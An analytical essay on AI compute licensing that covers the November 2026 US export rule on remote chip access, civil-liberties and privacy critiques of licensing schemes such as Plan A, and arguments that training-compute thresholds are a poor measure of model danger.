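Under the rule, the chip seller must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including whether people or companies from restricted countries own or control any of them, directly or indirectly. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use. The seller can then resolve the doubt, apply for a licence or give up the sale. The government therefore does not have to demand customer files from thousands of foreign companies, because chip sellers demand the information as a condition of business. Private firms thus collect facts about the clients of data centres in other countries and must be able to produce them for American officials.

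Computing power used exclusively for "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks products in an online shop or videos in a feed, is exempt if the supplier files details with BIS. Any system that generates text, images or software does not qualify. Katten noticed that the preamble contradicts the rule by giving operators serving recommender systems 90 days and then requiring a licence, although the rule exempts them. The exemption is also awkward to enforce because a list of owners does not show whether the chips are used for anything else.

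### Five countries, monthly reports and the ninety days

The rule also now requires a licence for shipments of the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS thinks chips sent there are more likely to end up with prohibited users. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 45 countries that face such a requirement, up from about 40. The National Law Review reports that officials will consider how effective a country's own export controls are and how well it cooperates with BIS on enforcement when they decide on licences.

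American-headquartered companies are exempt from this requirement, but their suppliers must report every month. Each report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. A Microsoft data centre in Malaysia would therefore appear in an ongoing American record of who received which chips, but the listed items don't include what the chips compute.

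Data centres that were already providing restricted companies with more than the threshold amount have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. After that they face "future export restrictions". According to Legal 500, the rule does not explain what happens if an operator applies in time but receives no answer, or which factors will decide its application. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle operators to the information they now need about their customers' customers. An operator could also be obliged under another country's law to supply a Chinese tenant with computing power that it needs American permission to deliver.

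BIS will judge licence applications for chip rentals case by case, but it still applies a presumption of denial to direct sales of the most advanced chips to Chinese companies. On paper, a Chinese company therefore has a better chance of a licence for the newest chips if it rents them abroad than if it tries to buy them. Nobody has yet seen the decisions that will determine how much better that chance is.

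### Doubts about the legal authority, and the bills in Congress

BIS used to tell companies that its rules did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale quotes that guidance and notes that BIS later supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access. That support suggests the bureau thought it needed a new law. Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced the bill, told Congress that existing controls on physical exports did not cover the cloud. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law.

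The bureau's best defence is probably that the November rule controls chips, which the bureau has clear power to do, and only attaches conditions to their use. This argument works reasonably well for new shipments but less well for the 90-day requirement, where an operator has already bought its hardware and is only continuing a service. WilmerHale could not identify which prohibition the licences under that requirement would lift.

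BIS also says in the preamble that the 2023 restriction on exports "for an entity" in China has always covered data centres whose exclusive or main remote user is a Chinese company, meaning one that takes more than half of the compute. Because the test is based on a share of compute rather than an amount, it might apply to centres much smaller than 750 H100s. BIS wants companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call such assertions "contestable", and the National Law Review's *Toaster* article ridicules the idea that the prohibition had existed since 2023 without most of the industry noticing. Katten suggest talking to a lawyer before reporting a violation. A licensing system depends on what companies disclose, and they may well hesitate to tell BIS more than the law requires if they expect it to reinterpret old rules.

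Three further bills would add to the controls. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department track exported chips through technical checks on their location. The MATCH Act would press countries such as the Netherlands and Japan to adopt American restrictions on what Chinese chipmakers may buy. Global News listed measures of all three kinds among the proposals senators were pursuing in mid-November 2026, when none of the bills was yet law. If any of them passes, it will most likely be as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress normally passes in December. Bills that fail to pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

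The AI Overwatch Act responds to a real weakness in case-by-case licensing. The executive can trade licences for other things, such as a better mood before a summit, instead of judging them on military grounds alone. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the November rule, an unusual statement that WilmerHale take as a sign of disagreement inside the government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the Commerce Department was late in restricting chip exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said that he understood both sides.

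### Objections from other governments and from industry

Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the November rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and accused Washington of interfering in China's trade with other countries. The accusation of interference is hard to dismiss. Most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan, and many never pass through the United States. American law covers them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies to goods made abroad with American technology and still applies after a foreign manufacturer builds the chip into a server. American officials can therefore forbid a German company from serving a Singaporean one.

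BIS answers that the new control is a "logical extension" of those on shipment, because buyers could otherwise evade them by renting compute. That explains why Washington wants the power but gives Malaysia no particular reason to accept it. According to the preamble, however, the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. To refuse the terms, Malaysia would have to do without the chips or buy from China.

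Allied governments objected more to the Diffusion Rule. The European Commission complained that it would downgrade dozens of countries to "second-tier status", and its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said EU members were an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The November rule resolves much of this complaint. Katten advise that data centres in Europe may still buy American hardware for ordinary customers, but must now answer suppliers' questions about who those customers are. Treatment elsewhere is uneven. Most shipments to the United Arab Emirates need licences, but with a presumption of approval, and approved companies there need none. Holland & Knight warn that Israeli chip designers cannot obtain "authorized" status and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

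The chip industry's main objection is that losing sales now would leave less money for research, leading to worse chips later and a weaker country. SIA (2024), the trade association of American chipmakers, told BIS that overseas markets make up more than 80% of American semiconductor sales and that this income funds the research that keeps American companies ahead. The 80% figure covers all types of semiconductors in all foreign markets, so it is a poor guide to the cost of losing some Chinese demand for AI chips. If other customers are waiting for every chip Nvidia can make, a refused sale costs it almost nothing, but the industry's argument is much stronger when there is a surplus of chips.

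Nvidia called the Diffusion Rule "unprecedented and misguided" and said it would do nothing for American security. Chipmakers also warned that countries facing limits would turn to Chinese suppliers, and that the United States would lose both sales and influence. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule had sent a message to 120 nations that they "couldn't necessarily count on us" for AI. The chipmakers' warning holds only to the extent that China has good enough chips to spare, but a government planning a data centre will also consider the next ten years. In under two years, it would have seen Washington publish a worldwide scheme, drop it, draft another, withdraw that too, and then regulate renting with three days' notice. Buyers might be less likely to turn to Huawei under a stable rule, even a strict one.

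Concern for American influence could also be a reason to prefer renting, since an American ally can cut off access to a chip in Malaysia but not to one sold to Shenzhen. Yet in 2026 Washington made it easier to sell chips to China and harder to rent them out abroad. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reported, on the day BIS released the rule, that President Trump had defended selling less advanced chips as "a good thing, not a bad thing". The two policies are consistent if the aim is to sell China limited numbers of older chips while keeping the newest out of its reach, because the January rule covers nothing more advanced than the H200 and its equivalents, while a foreign cloud could offer anything Nvidia makes. But they are based on the belief that China will keep buying second-best American chips instead of investing in its own, and Guo said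 that Beijing would take whatever measures it needed to protect its interests.

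## The case against compute licensing on grounds of liberty and privacy

Supporters of licensing, whether they worry about dangerous models or about China, want governments to know who holds AI chips so that officials can deny them to some people. Critics concerned about liberty think this knowledge and power are themselves the danger. They often make three claims at once, usually under a label such as "Orwellian": that monitoring would expose private activity, that the apparatus would grow, and that whoever grants access to compute controls everything that depends on it. A good reply to one claim may not answer the other two.

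### Privacy, expansion and control

The privacy argument is about what officials would see:

1. A government can enforce a licence only by checking who uses large amounts of compute and, in most versions, what they use it for.
2. People use that compute for private things, such as a reporter's research, a company's plans or a chatbot conversation about an illness.
3. Checks good enough to catch violations will also expose some of this.
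4. So licensing lets officials look into the lives of people they have no reason to suspect.

Most of the dispute is about whether licensing checks must expose private activity, which is partly an engineering question. An inspector can read a data centre's electricity meter without learning anything about users' private lives, such as their illnesses. Reading the AI traffic would reveal a great deal about them, which is why 1a3orn objects to making it readable.

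The expansion argument is about later governments:

1. Licensing needs a register, inspectors, legal powers over data centres and perhaps switches that halt chips.
2. Using all this for a new purpose costs much less than building it did.
3. A later government can change the law that limits its use.
4. So people should judge a scheme by what a worse government could do with it.

How often this happens is a historical question, and past monitoring powers are the best evidence on it. The control argument, by contrast, would hold even if the apparatus never grew and nobody watched anything:

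1. Publishing, research and business increasingly depend on AI, which depends on compute.
2. Whoever can refuse compute can therefore stop a particular publisher, laboratory or firm.
3. Officials with discretion over something valuable sometimes use it to reward friends and punish critics.
4. So licensing gives officials power over speech, research and business, whatever its stated purpose.

Licensing could let a government control who uses compute even if it never saw their data, just as a government that rationed newsprint could close a newspaper without reading an article. Privacy and control therefore need different safeguards. Encryption that hid all users' data from inspectors would answer the privacy argument, while published criteria and courts that can overturn a refusal would help limit the government's control.

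### The 2023 debate on pausing AI

Adam Thierer made an early version of the case in June 2023, in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. He was answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose five ways to control a dangerous technology included restricting access to materials and infrastructure, and setting up surveillance that could interrupt destructive acts. Thierer considered global control of AI both unwise and unlikely to work. In *Articles by Adam Thierer*, a page introducing his essays, he accused some policymakers of accepting a "very real existential risk", authoritarian control over computation and science, to avoid a hypothetical one. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance* (2024), he told Congress that "computational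 freedom" mattered for American competitiveness and security. This is a separate argument for the same freedom, and it would no longer be persuasive if restrictions turned out to help the United States compete.

Matthew Barnett made a more detailed argument about enforcement in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, part of a September 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum. Using an estimate of the brain's computing power, he reckoned that developers should eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10^24 FLOP, which then cost around $1 million. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945, so if an international ban raised hardware prices by 1,000%, to eleven times their former level, ordinary progress would cancel the increase in about a decade.

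Better algorithms would cancel the elevenfold increase sooner. Barnett cited an estimate that the compute needed for a given result in computer vision halves every nine months. If both trends held, the increase would last only about two years. To keep a ban working, governments would therefore have to stop people from improving algorithms, which researchers do through small experiments and published papers. Barnett thought this would require unprecedented monitoring, along with police powers over what people ordinarily consider free speech. He also expected a lasting ban to need something like a world government, because any country that broke it could become immensely rich.

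He doubted that a temporary pause would stay temporary. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was supposed to last three months and became part of a permanent phase-out. He put the chance of legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end, between 10% and 50%. He agreed that a clearly imminent AI catastrophe would be worse than a global police state, but he found the arguments for expecting one too abstract to justify building such a state.

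In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose thought that governments would probably fail to establish a global pause, and that if they succeeded, the institutions enforcing it would raise the risk of permanent tyranny. She left the second claim for Barnett and another contributor to argue, and wrote mainly about a pause that only some countries join. She expected illegal laboratories to rent hardware abroad, and enforcement to get harder as hardware became cheaper and smaller.

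Barnett and Belrose argued against a long ban, and their argument applies to some later proposals more than others. It is strongest against the MIRI draft treaty, which would forbid training above 10^24 FLOP, the amount Barnett thought might one day be enough for human-level AI. It is weaker against Plan A, which is supposed to end in 2040, though the German example is still relevant because someone would have to end the controls on time.

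### What civil-liberties groups said about cloud customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out the customer checks in Executive Order 14110. The rule would not have required anyone to get a licence, but it gave civil-liberties organisations a text to examine. They found that a rule aimed at foreigners would affect Americans too, because a cloud provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them.

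The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Comments on Commerce Dept. KYC NPRM* (2024) say that many providers would keep copies of customers' identity documents to show auditors that they had checked them. A driving licence does not prove that someone is an American citizen or permanent resident, since foreign visitors can get one, so customers would have to show a passport, a green card or possibly a birth certificate. The group said such files could endanger journalists, dissidents and frequent business travellers, among others, and asked the department to require providers to destroy the copies promptly. Providers would also have to keep their files on foreign customers for two years after an account closed, and the group warned that these records would attract the hackers whom the rule was meant to stop.

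The group objected on legal grounds to a proposed duty for cloud providers to report foreign customers who train certain large models. Under the Stored Communications Act, officials generally need a subpoena, a court order or a warrant to get a cloud customer's records. The proposed rule would have required providers to send such records to the department routinely. The draft also covered models with "potential capabilities" that "could be used" in malicious cyber activity, wording so loose that the group thought almost any large model might qualify. The department could still have narrowed the definition, which relied on technical conditions the department had not yet published.

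Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) also objects to identity checks at all infrastructure cloud providers, calling them a threat to online speech and commerce. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) add that sharing customer information would create new privacy risks and make American providers less competitive. Heim and colleagues had expected little privacy burden from checks limited to large direct buyers, but the government's draft had no such limit.

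These comments support the privacy argument against one badly drafted rule, not against compute licensing as such. Both the Center for Democracy & Technology and ITIF endorsed the aim of keeping foreign attackers off American clouds. The Center pointed out that investigators with a proper reason can already obtain customer records through legal process.

A mandatory monitoring scheme might also violate the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches. According to the legal article *Compute Monitoring*, courts may treat a provider as an agent of the government if it has no reason of its own to monitor customer data. A provider that looks for hackers to protect its own network is therefore in a safer legal position than one that watches customers only because its licence requires it. Encryption can strengthen a customer's claim to privacy, but the third-party doctrine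 may weaken it, because courts have often given less protection to information that people hand to a business.

Some advocacy groups reject the need for permission altogether. Alliance for the Future's *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information* (2025) attributes the success of Google, Microsoft and Amazon to their never having needed a licence to innovate. It argues that the law should punish people who misuse AI rather than restrict the technology, just as the law bans drunk driving rather than cars. This works for harms that a court can deal with afterwards, but not for the irreparable catastrophe that supporters of licensing fear. The Alliance answers that such scenarios lack evidence.

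### Krier's critique of Plan A and the reply

Plan A revived the argument in July 2026. Séb Krier, who leads policy work on artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind, published nine objections, and the AI Futures Project answered them in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. Krier thinks that governments made most of the horrors of the past possible, and that the plan gives too much weight to the danger from powerful companies and too little to the danger from powerful governments. He points to network taps, which copy the data passing between chips or in and out of a data centre, and to the power to shut down 90% of training compute. He found barely any discussion of how officials might abuse these tools, and the appendix on the subject did not persuade him.

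He also says that the verification system is built to detect violations of the deal, not to prevent abuse. Suppose American officials used the taps to work out which data centre served an opposition newspaper, and then delayed that data centre's next permit. Chinese inspectors would have nothing to report, because the United States would not have trained a forbidden model, and they would have little reason to care. Both governments could fully comply with the agreement while using the equipment against their own citizens.

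The AI Futures Project replied that the American government already has these powers. It can see inside data centres if it wants to, and the president can take over a company under the Defense Production Act or block a model's release with export controls. The taps are meant to spread power by letting the public and foreign governments see what the American government can see now. The project expects officials to find it harder to bully companies, because outsiders could check whether a blocked model was really more dangerous than its rivals.

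This answer is fair on the power to stop a company but weaker on the power to watch one. If the Center for Democracy & Technology reads the Stored Communications Act correctly, officials can't look at cloud customers' records whenever they want. One reader of the exchange made a similar point about the president, who loses political capital when he uses his powers and may be overruled by a court. Permanent taps would remove some of these obstacles. Publishing a company's training code also reveals what the company does, but little about what officials do with the taps. In the scenario, the public can see what regulators are doing and why, but Krier doubts that the Chinese state would ever work like that. One of the plan's authors later conceded that it involves governments in AI more than they are now, and that this is a real drawback for anyone who expects them to do it badly.

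Other critics object on constitutional grounds. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected many of these objections in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, granted that the plan's aims were anti-authoritarian but thought its proposals violated at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect speech and privacy. Mowshowitz answered that free countries already restrict people more than this, and for worse reasons, through tax reporting, the war on drugs and the Covid lockdowns. His examples suggest that "totalitarian" is an exaggeration, but they do not show that another such power would be harmless, and he wants to roll back many of the existing ones.

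Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks the two sides' underlying disagreement is about how capable AI will become. He would join the critics if he were confident that AI was a normal technology, and would be closer to Plan A if he were confident that superintelligence was coming by 2030, but he is confident of neither. He suggests that both sides should agree now on events, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make everyone more open to a slowdown. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement.

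Beliefs about superintelligence explain a lot of the dispute, though not all of it. One participant in the discussion of Krier's critique expects superintelligence and says this expectation is central to some of his concerns about the plan. A person can fear the governments that would control AI because they believe it will be enormously powerful.

Buterin also argues that a switch that can only stop everyone's chips at once gives its holder less power over individuals than one that can cut off chosen people, and he credits Plan A with the safer kind. But a government grants licences to one applicant at a time, so the control argument still applies to licensing.

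### Alexander's comparison with controlled medicines

Scott Alexander gives the fullest reply to the charge of surveillance in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He writes that a regulation can do harm directly, by making something more expensive or unavailable, or indirectly, through its enforcement. A ban on cocaine deprives people of cocaine, but it also led to unannounced police raids, street searches and Mexican cartels. Critics who talk of a surveillance state must mean indirect harm. Alexander asks why paperwork for chip factories would cause such harm when paperwork for other industries does not.

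Alexander's model is the American system for controlled medicines such as Xanax, which treats anxiety, and Adderall, which treats attention disorders. Factories must register and accept inspections. Pharmacies face similar requirements and have to prove that their premises are secure. A month's supply of Xanax still costs only $14, and drug companies keep bringing out new versions of stimulants. Doctors and patients suffer from extra forms, missed prescriptions and occasional severe shortages. But the system has not produced a global panopticon, and Alexander says that most people who don't manufacture Xanax were not affected at all. Chip factories should be easier to regulate because there are fewer of them and they have bigger owners. He expects the chip industry to go from about average to more annoying than 95% of industries to work in. He also expects chip prices to rise by perhaps a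 few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing power already falls by 30% a year.

Alexander adds that people already live with much more surveillance than Plan A proposes. His bank knows who sold him a $9.99 sandwich. OpenAI staff debated whether to tell the police about a user's violent posts months before that user killed eight people in Canada in February 2026. Plan A would require zero data retention for consumer AI, so providers would not store questions or answers. He also notes that people who call Plan A dystopian said nothing when the Trump administration imposed customer checks and laboratory tests on chip exports in January. But that rule covers sales to China and Macau, so Americans worried about their own liberty had less reason to notice it.

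He accepts that the plan has drawbacks, including the ban on training new open-weight models. But nobody expects governments to adopt it before the danger is obvious, which in the scenario happens in 2028 or 2029. He also thinks critics should offer the public an alternative without drawbacks of its own, since the current race could end in a dictatorship too.

The medicine comparison depends on what each system records and about whom:

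| System | What it records | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine registry | Every sale of a controlled medicine to a customer | Factories, pharmacies and each patient |
| Plan A's register | Who makes, buys and hosts AI chips, and the size of training runs | Chip firms and data centres; customers mainly through prices |
| Plan A's monitoring | Evidence of what code the chips run; taps also copy data in transit | Data centres, and possibly everyone who uses their services |

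Comparing the register with the medicine rules favours Plan A more than Alexander claims. Pharmacies enter each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can read, so people who take Adderall are recorded there, while a register of chip factories and data centres would contain hardly any private individuals. Alexander is also too quick to say that the medicine rules left most people alone, because they left alone only the people who didn't need the medicine.

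The comparison with medicine regulation works badly for monitoring. A factory inspector counts pills and doesn't need to know what patients do after taking them. But a chip runs for years and serves thousands of people, and Plan A's inspectors need to know what it is doing all that time. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, which describes one way to do such checks, accepts that the evidence includes customer data. Inspectors would therefore receive only signed hashes, short codes that commit the operator to the data without revealing it, and could later demand to check a random sample of the data inside a secure environment. Unlike a pill, a chip could also be switched off from another country.

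Alexander's cocaine example also suggests when chip rules might lead to intrusive policing. Police searched homes and streets for cocaine because many people wanted it and could easily hide small amounts. Chips are more like Xanax as long as dangerous training needs a building full of them. If Barnett is right about falling costs, chips will become more like cocaine, because dangerous training will need fewer of them and they will be easier to hide.

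### Computers that refuse their owners' programs

Alexander assures households that the rules would not affect their laptops, because an H100 costs $40,000 and a cheaper machine therefore does not contain one. Some owners of powerful home computers are less reassured, because they build their machines from old server parts, which get cheaper every year. If the price of computing power falls by 30% a year, the rate Alexander cites, what costs $40,000 now would cost about $2,300 in eight years. Plan A covers specialised AI chips, so a hobbyist who wanted a used H100 in the 2030s would apparently need permission to buy it.

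These owners object even more to consumer chips that cannot train AI. Alexander prefers such chips to a tax or a cap on production, since people could then buy as many as they liked. But the owner's computer would be unable to run certain programs because a government had told the manufacturer to block them. Film and music companies use similar locks to stop copying. The privacy argument hardly applies, because a locked chip need not send information to anyone. The control argument still applies, and so does the expansion argument if manufacturers can change the lock after the sale. Training also uses much the same arithmetic as graphics and scientific simulation, so a crude lock could slow down work unrelated to AI.

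Plan A would use these measures only if consumer hardware doubles, and Alexander suggests that the world may never need them if AI doesn't cause an economic boom. But he also estimates that the doubling would come in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, even without a boom.

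## The case that hardware is the wrong thing to license

Other critics argue that licensing large amounts of compute would miss many dangerous models even if every chip owner complied, because the amount of computation that goes into a model is a poor guide to the harm it can do. They therefore doubt that licensing would provide the protection its supporters expect in return for some loss of liberty.

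### Training compute as a measure of danger

Hooker (2024) points out in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that no government has explained why its threshold is 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP rather than another number. She thinks the link between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, to support any fixed number.

Much of her evidence concerns small models that beat large ones. Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters (weights), easily loses to Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion. On one public leaderboard, the best daily score among models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. This evidence is a little weaker than it seems, because it compares the sizes of models and not the compute used to train them. A developer can train a small model on a great deal of text, which brings its FLOP count closer to a large model's.

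Hooker's point about prediction is harder to answer. Scaling laws forecast how well a model will guess the next word, but a regulator wants to know when the model will be able to help someone make a weapon. Some skills, such as writing code, have improved predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, while others have improved erratically. Researchers also often have fewer than 100 models to estimate a trend from.

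The lower reporting threshold for biological models in Executive Order 14110 was both too broad and too easy to avoid. xTrimoPGLM, a protein model, exceeded it sixfold, though in Hooker's view its risk was not clearly different from that of earlier models. A developer could also avoid the threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data, and then only the general threshold, a thousand times higher, would apply. FLOP counts also don't reflect safety work, so a model trained to refuse dangerous requests counts the same as one that answers them.

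Hooker had a stake in the debate. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer that draws on her essay, identifies her as head of Cohere For AI, the research arm of a company that builds language models. But several supporters of compute controls worked at OpenAI, so neither side is much more impartial than the other.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies, much as Heim and colleagues do, that new dangers will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute. That is compatible with most of what Hooker says, because a threshold can be a reasonable way to find the first general-purpose model with a dangerous skill but a bad way to find later ones, or specialised models that never needed much compute.

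### How better algorithms wear down a threshold

The fiftieth model to reach a given ability usually takes much less compute to train than the first. If better algorithms and data divide the compute needed by *r* each year, an ability that takes *C* FLOP to reach today will take *C*/*r*^*t* FLOP after *t* years. The effect on a licence depends heavily on *r*, which researchers have struggled to measure.

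In 2024 Anson Ho and co-authors estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of about 3 each year, using models from 2012 to 2023 and counting only pre-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed models that had taken different tests on a single scale and found faster progress, though broadly consistent with earlier work. A factor of about 6 a year, with wide uncertainty, is a reasonable reading of the newer evidence. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by the research institute Epoch AI, collects estimates whose error bars run from 1.1 to 300. Its author guesses 10 and gives an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. The range is wide partly because many developers don't publish their training compute, and partly because models soon get nearly full marks on any test,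 which makes comparisons over long periods difficult.

For developers who are catching up, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability may fall even faster. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examines models from 2023 to 2025 that reached some level of ability with less training compute than any earlier model. For each level, the author fitted a line through those models to estimate how quickly the compute fell. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted toward the levels the author trusted most was about 60-fold. The author forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

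Here is what happens over three years to a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today, with the number of H100s that could train it in ninety days at 40% of full speed:

| Yearly fall in compute | FLOP needed after three years | H100s for ninety days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 3x | 3.7 x 10^24 | 1,200 |
| 6x | 4.6 x 10^23 | 150 |
| 10x | 10^23 | 32 |
| 16x | 2.4 x 10^22 | 8 |

At 3x, the developer would still need a cluster slightly larger than the size at which Aguirre's proposal requires permission. At 6x, the run would need a fifth of the November export rule's limit of 750 H100s. At 16x, one ordinary server would be enough, and even the MIRI draft treaty would not require its owner to register it.

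The last row probably overstates the problem for a licence that works. Developers who are behind catch up partly by distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Followers could catch up this way from 2023 to 2025 because the leaders kept releasing better models. If a licence held the leaders back, followers would have less to copy.

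Small developers may also gain less from new algorithms than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale at 2023 levels of compute, to two changes. One was the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Both help more as training runs grow. In one comparison that Epoch AI reports, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 x 10^16. If that pattern holds, much of the measured progress came from using more compute, and a developer with a few hundred chips would not get the full benefit. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the paper extrapolates across five orders of magnitude to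 reach the scale of real models.

A fixed threshold misses a growing number of dangerous models, but it also covers more models overall because developers keep increasing the size of their training runs. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, up from three or four in March 2024, and that 81 will have passed 10^26. A licensing office would therefore handle more applications each year, many of them for models no more capable than ones already in everyday use.

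### Compute spent after training

A developer can also improve a model after training by letting it do more work on each question. The model might write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or produce a hundred answers from which another program picks the best. Pistillo and colleagues cite a survey of techniques applied after training, including these, which found that many improve a model as much as five times the training compute would, and some as much as twenty times would.

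A model trained with 10^25 FLOP could then perform like one trained with 2 x 10^26, well above the 2023 American threshold, while its official FLOP count hardly changed. The extra computation happens at inference, which doesn't count toward training thresholds, and it is tiny compared with training. On the figures given earlier for GPT-3, a thousand inferences use one billionth of the compute that trained the model. Developers can plan for this by training a smaller model and using more compute each time somebody runs it. Fine-tuning also adds little to the count, typically taking less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

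This weakens rules about training runs more than it weakens rules about chips, because inference needs hardware too. The November export rule and Aguirre's limit on running models both cover inference, but they restrain only harms that take a lot of it. A person who needs one good answer about how to grow a virus can get it from a handful of chips, even if the model has to run for a day.

### A first filter or a permit

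Pistillo and colleagues, most of them at the Institute for Law & AI, accept nearly all these limitations. They recommend treating a threshold as a "filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", with a procedure for revising it. The EU's AI Act works roughly this way. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission can change the threshold, and can impose the same duties on a model below it if that model is as capable as those above it.

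A regulator could instead ignore FLOP and test what models can do. But a model can't be tested before it exists, whereas a developer can calculate its training compute while planning the run. Test results can also mislead, because the questions may have leaked into the training data and small changes in wording can alter the score. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), argue that regulators should use both methods rather than choose between them. They also see promise in "effective compute", which multiplies the actual FLOP by the gain in efficiency since some base year, much as economists adjust prices for inflation. Regulators would first have to agree on the gain, and current estimates of it differ by a factor of hundreds.

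Using compute as a filter is easier to defend for reporting duties than for licences. If a threshold wrongly catches a harmless model, a reporting rule requires its developer to do some paperwork and testing, while a licensing rule makes the developer wait and perhaps abandon the project. American drug regulators can justify such delays because they judge evidence from trials of the drug itself. Carpenter (2024) examines whether this kind of approval would suit frontier AI and finds several ways it fits poorly, including that the product is hard to define and its harms are deeply uncertain. A developer also needs a training licence before there is a model to test. The regulator can ask for more than a FLOP count, and one American model bill that Pistillo and colleagues describe would have required a safety plan with the application. A licence to buy chips comes even earlier, when a company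 ordering 10,000 of them may not know which models it will train on them in their fourth year of use.

Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that moves. Each year regulators would examine the top 5 to 10% of models, ranked on an index that combined compute with tests for the risks they cared about. The EU similarly defines the risk of poverty as having less than 60% of the median income, so the threshold moves as incomes do. Ranking models this way would guarantee regulators a manageable workload and include models already in use. It suits examination after release much better than permission before training, since a developer cannot know in advance how its model will rank. A percentile also identifies the year's riskiest models without showing whether they are dangerous. If a fifth of all models could help build a weapon, at least half of those would go unexamined.

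### Small developers and incumbents

Lowering the threshold to keep up with better algorithms would extend licensing to developers with much less money. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour for an H100, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, which only a large company or a government can afford. If algorithms became 3x more efficient each year, the equivalent run would cost about $5 million after three years at the same rent, and a start-up could raise that. At 6x a year, it would cost about $650,000, which a well-funded university laboratory could afford. By then the licensing office would have hundreds of applicants. Pistillo and colleagues count more than 200 models above 10^23 FLOP when they wrote, compared with two in 2017.

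To protect small developers, California's vetoed bill covered a new model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million. The cost test spares universities, but it also exempts any dangerous model that has become cheap to train, and those models are the reason for lowering the threshold. If progress is anywhere near the central estimates, a regulator therefore can't both limit its attention to rich developers and keep covering models at a fixed level of danger for more than a few years.

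Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, drew a similar conclusion in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They noted that Falcon, then one of the best open-source language models, had been trained in two months on fewer than 400 chips, for what they estimated was less than $1 million. They wrote that licensing would "at most, buy a few years of time" and, like Barnett, expected enforcement to need more surveillance as costs fell. People who think the next few years are unusually dangerous might still find that delay worthwhile, and gaining time is the purpose of the deal in Plan A.

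Kapoor and Narayanan also expect licensing to entrench the largest companies. If thousands of apps ran on the same few models, an attacker who found a flaw in one model could exploit it in every app that used that model, and a job applicant rejected by one hiring program might be rejected by every employer. The owners of those models would have great influence over what people can say and read. They would also have more weight in debates about their own regulation, since they could dismiss critics as outsiders. It didn't help the case for licensing that Sam Altman, the head of a leading company, urged Congress to create an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* considers his proposal insufficient by itself.

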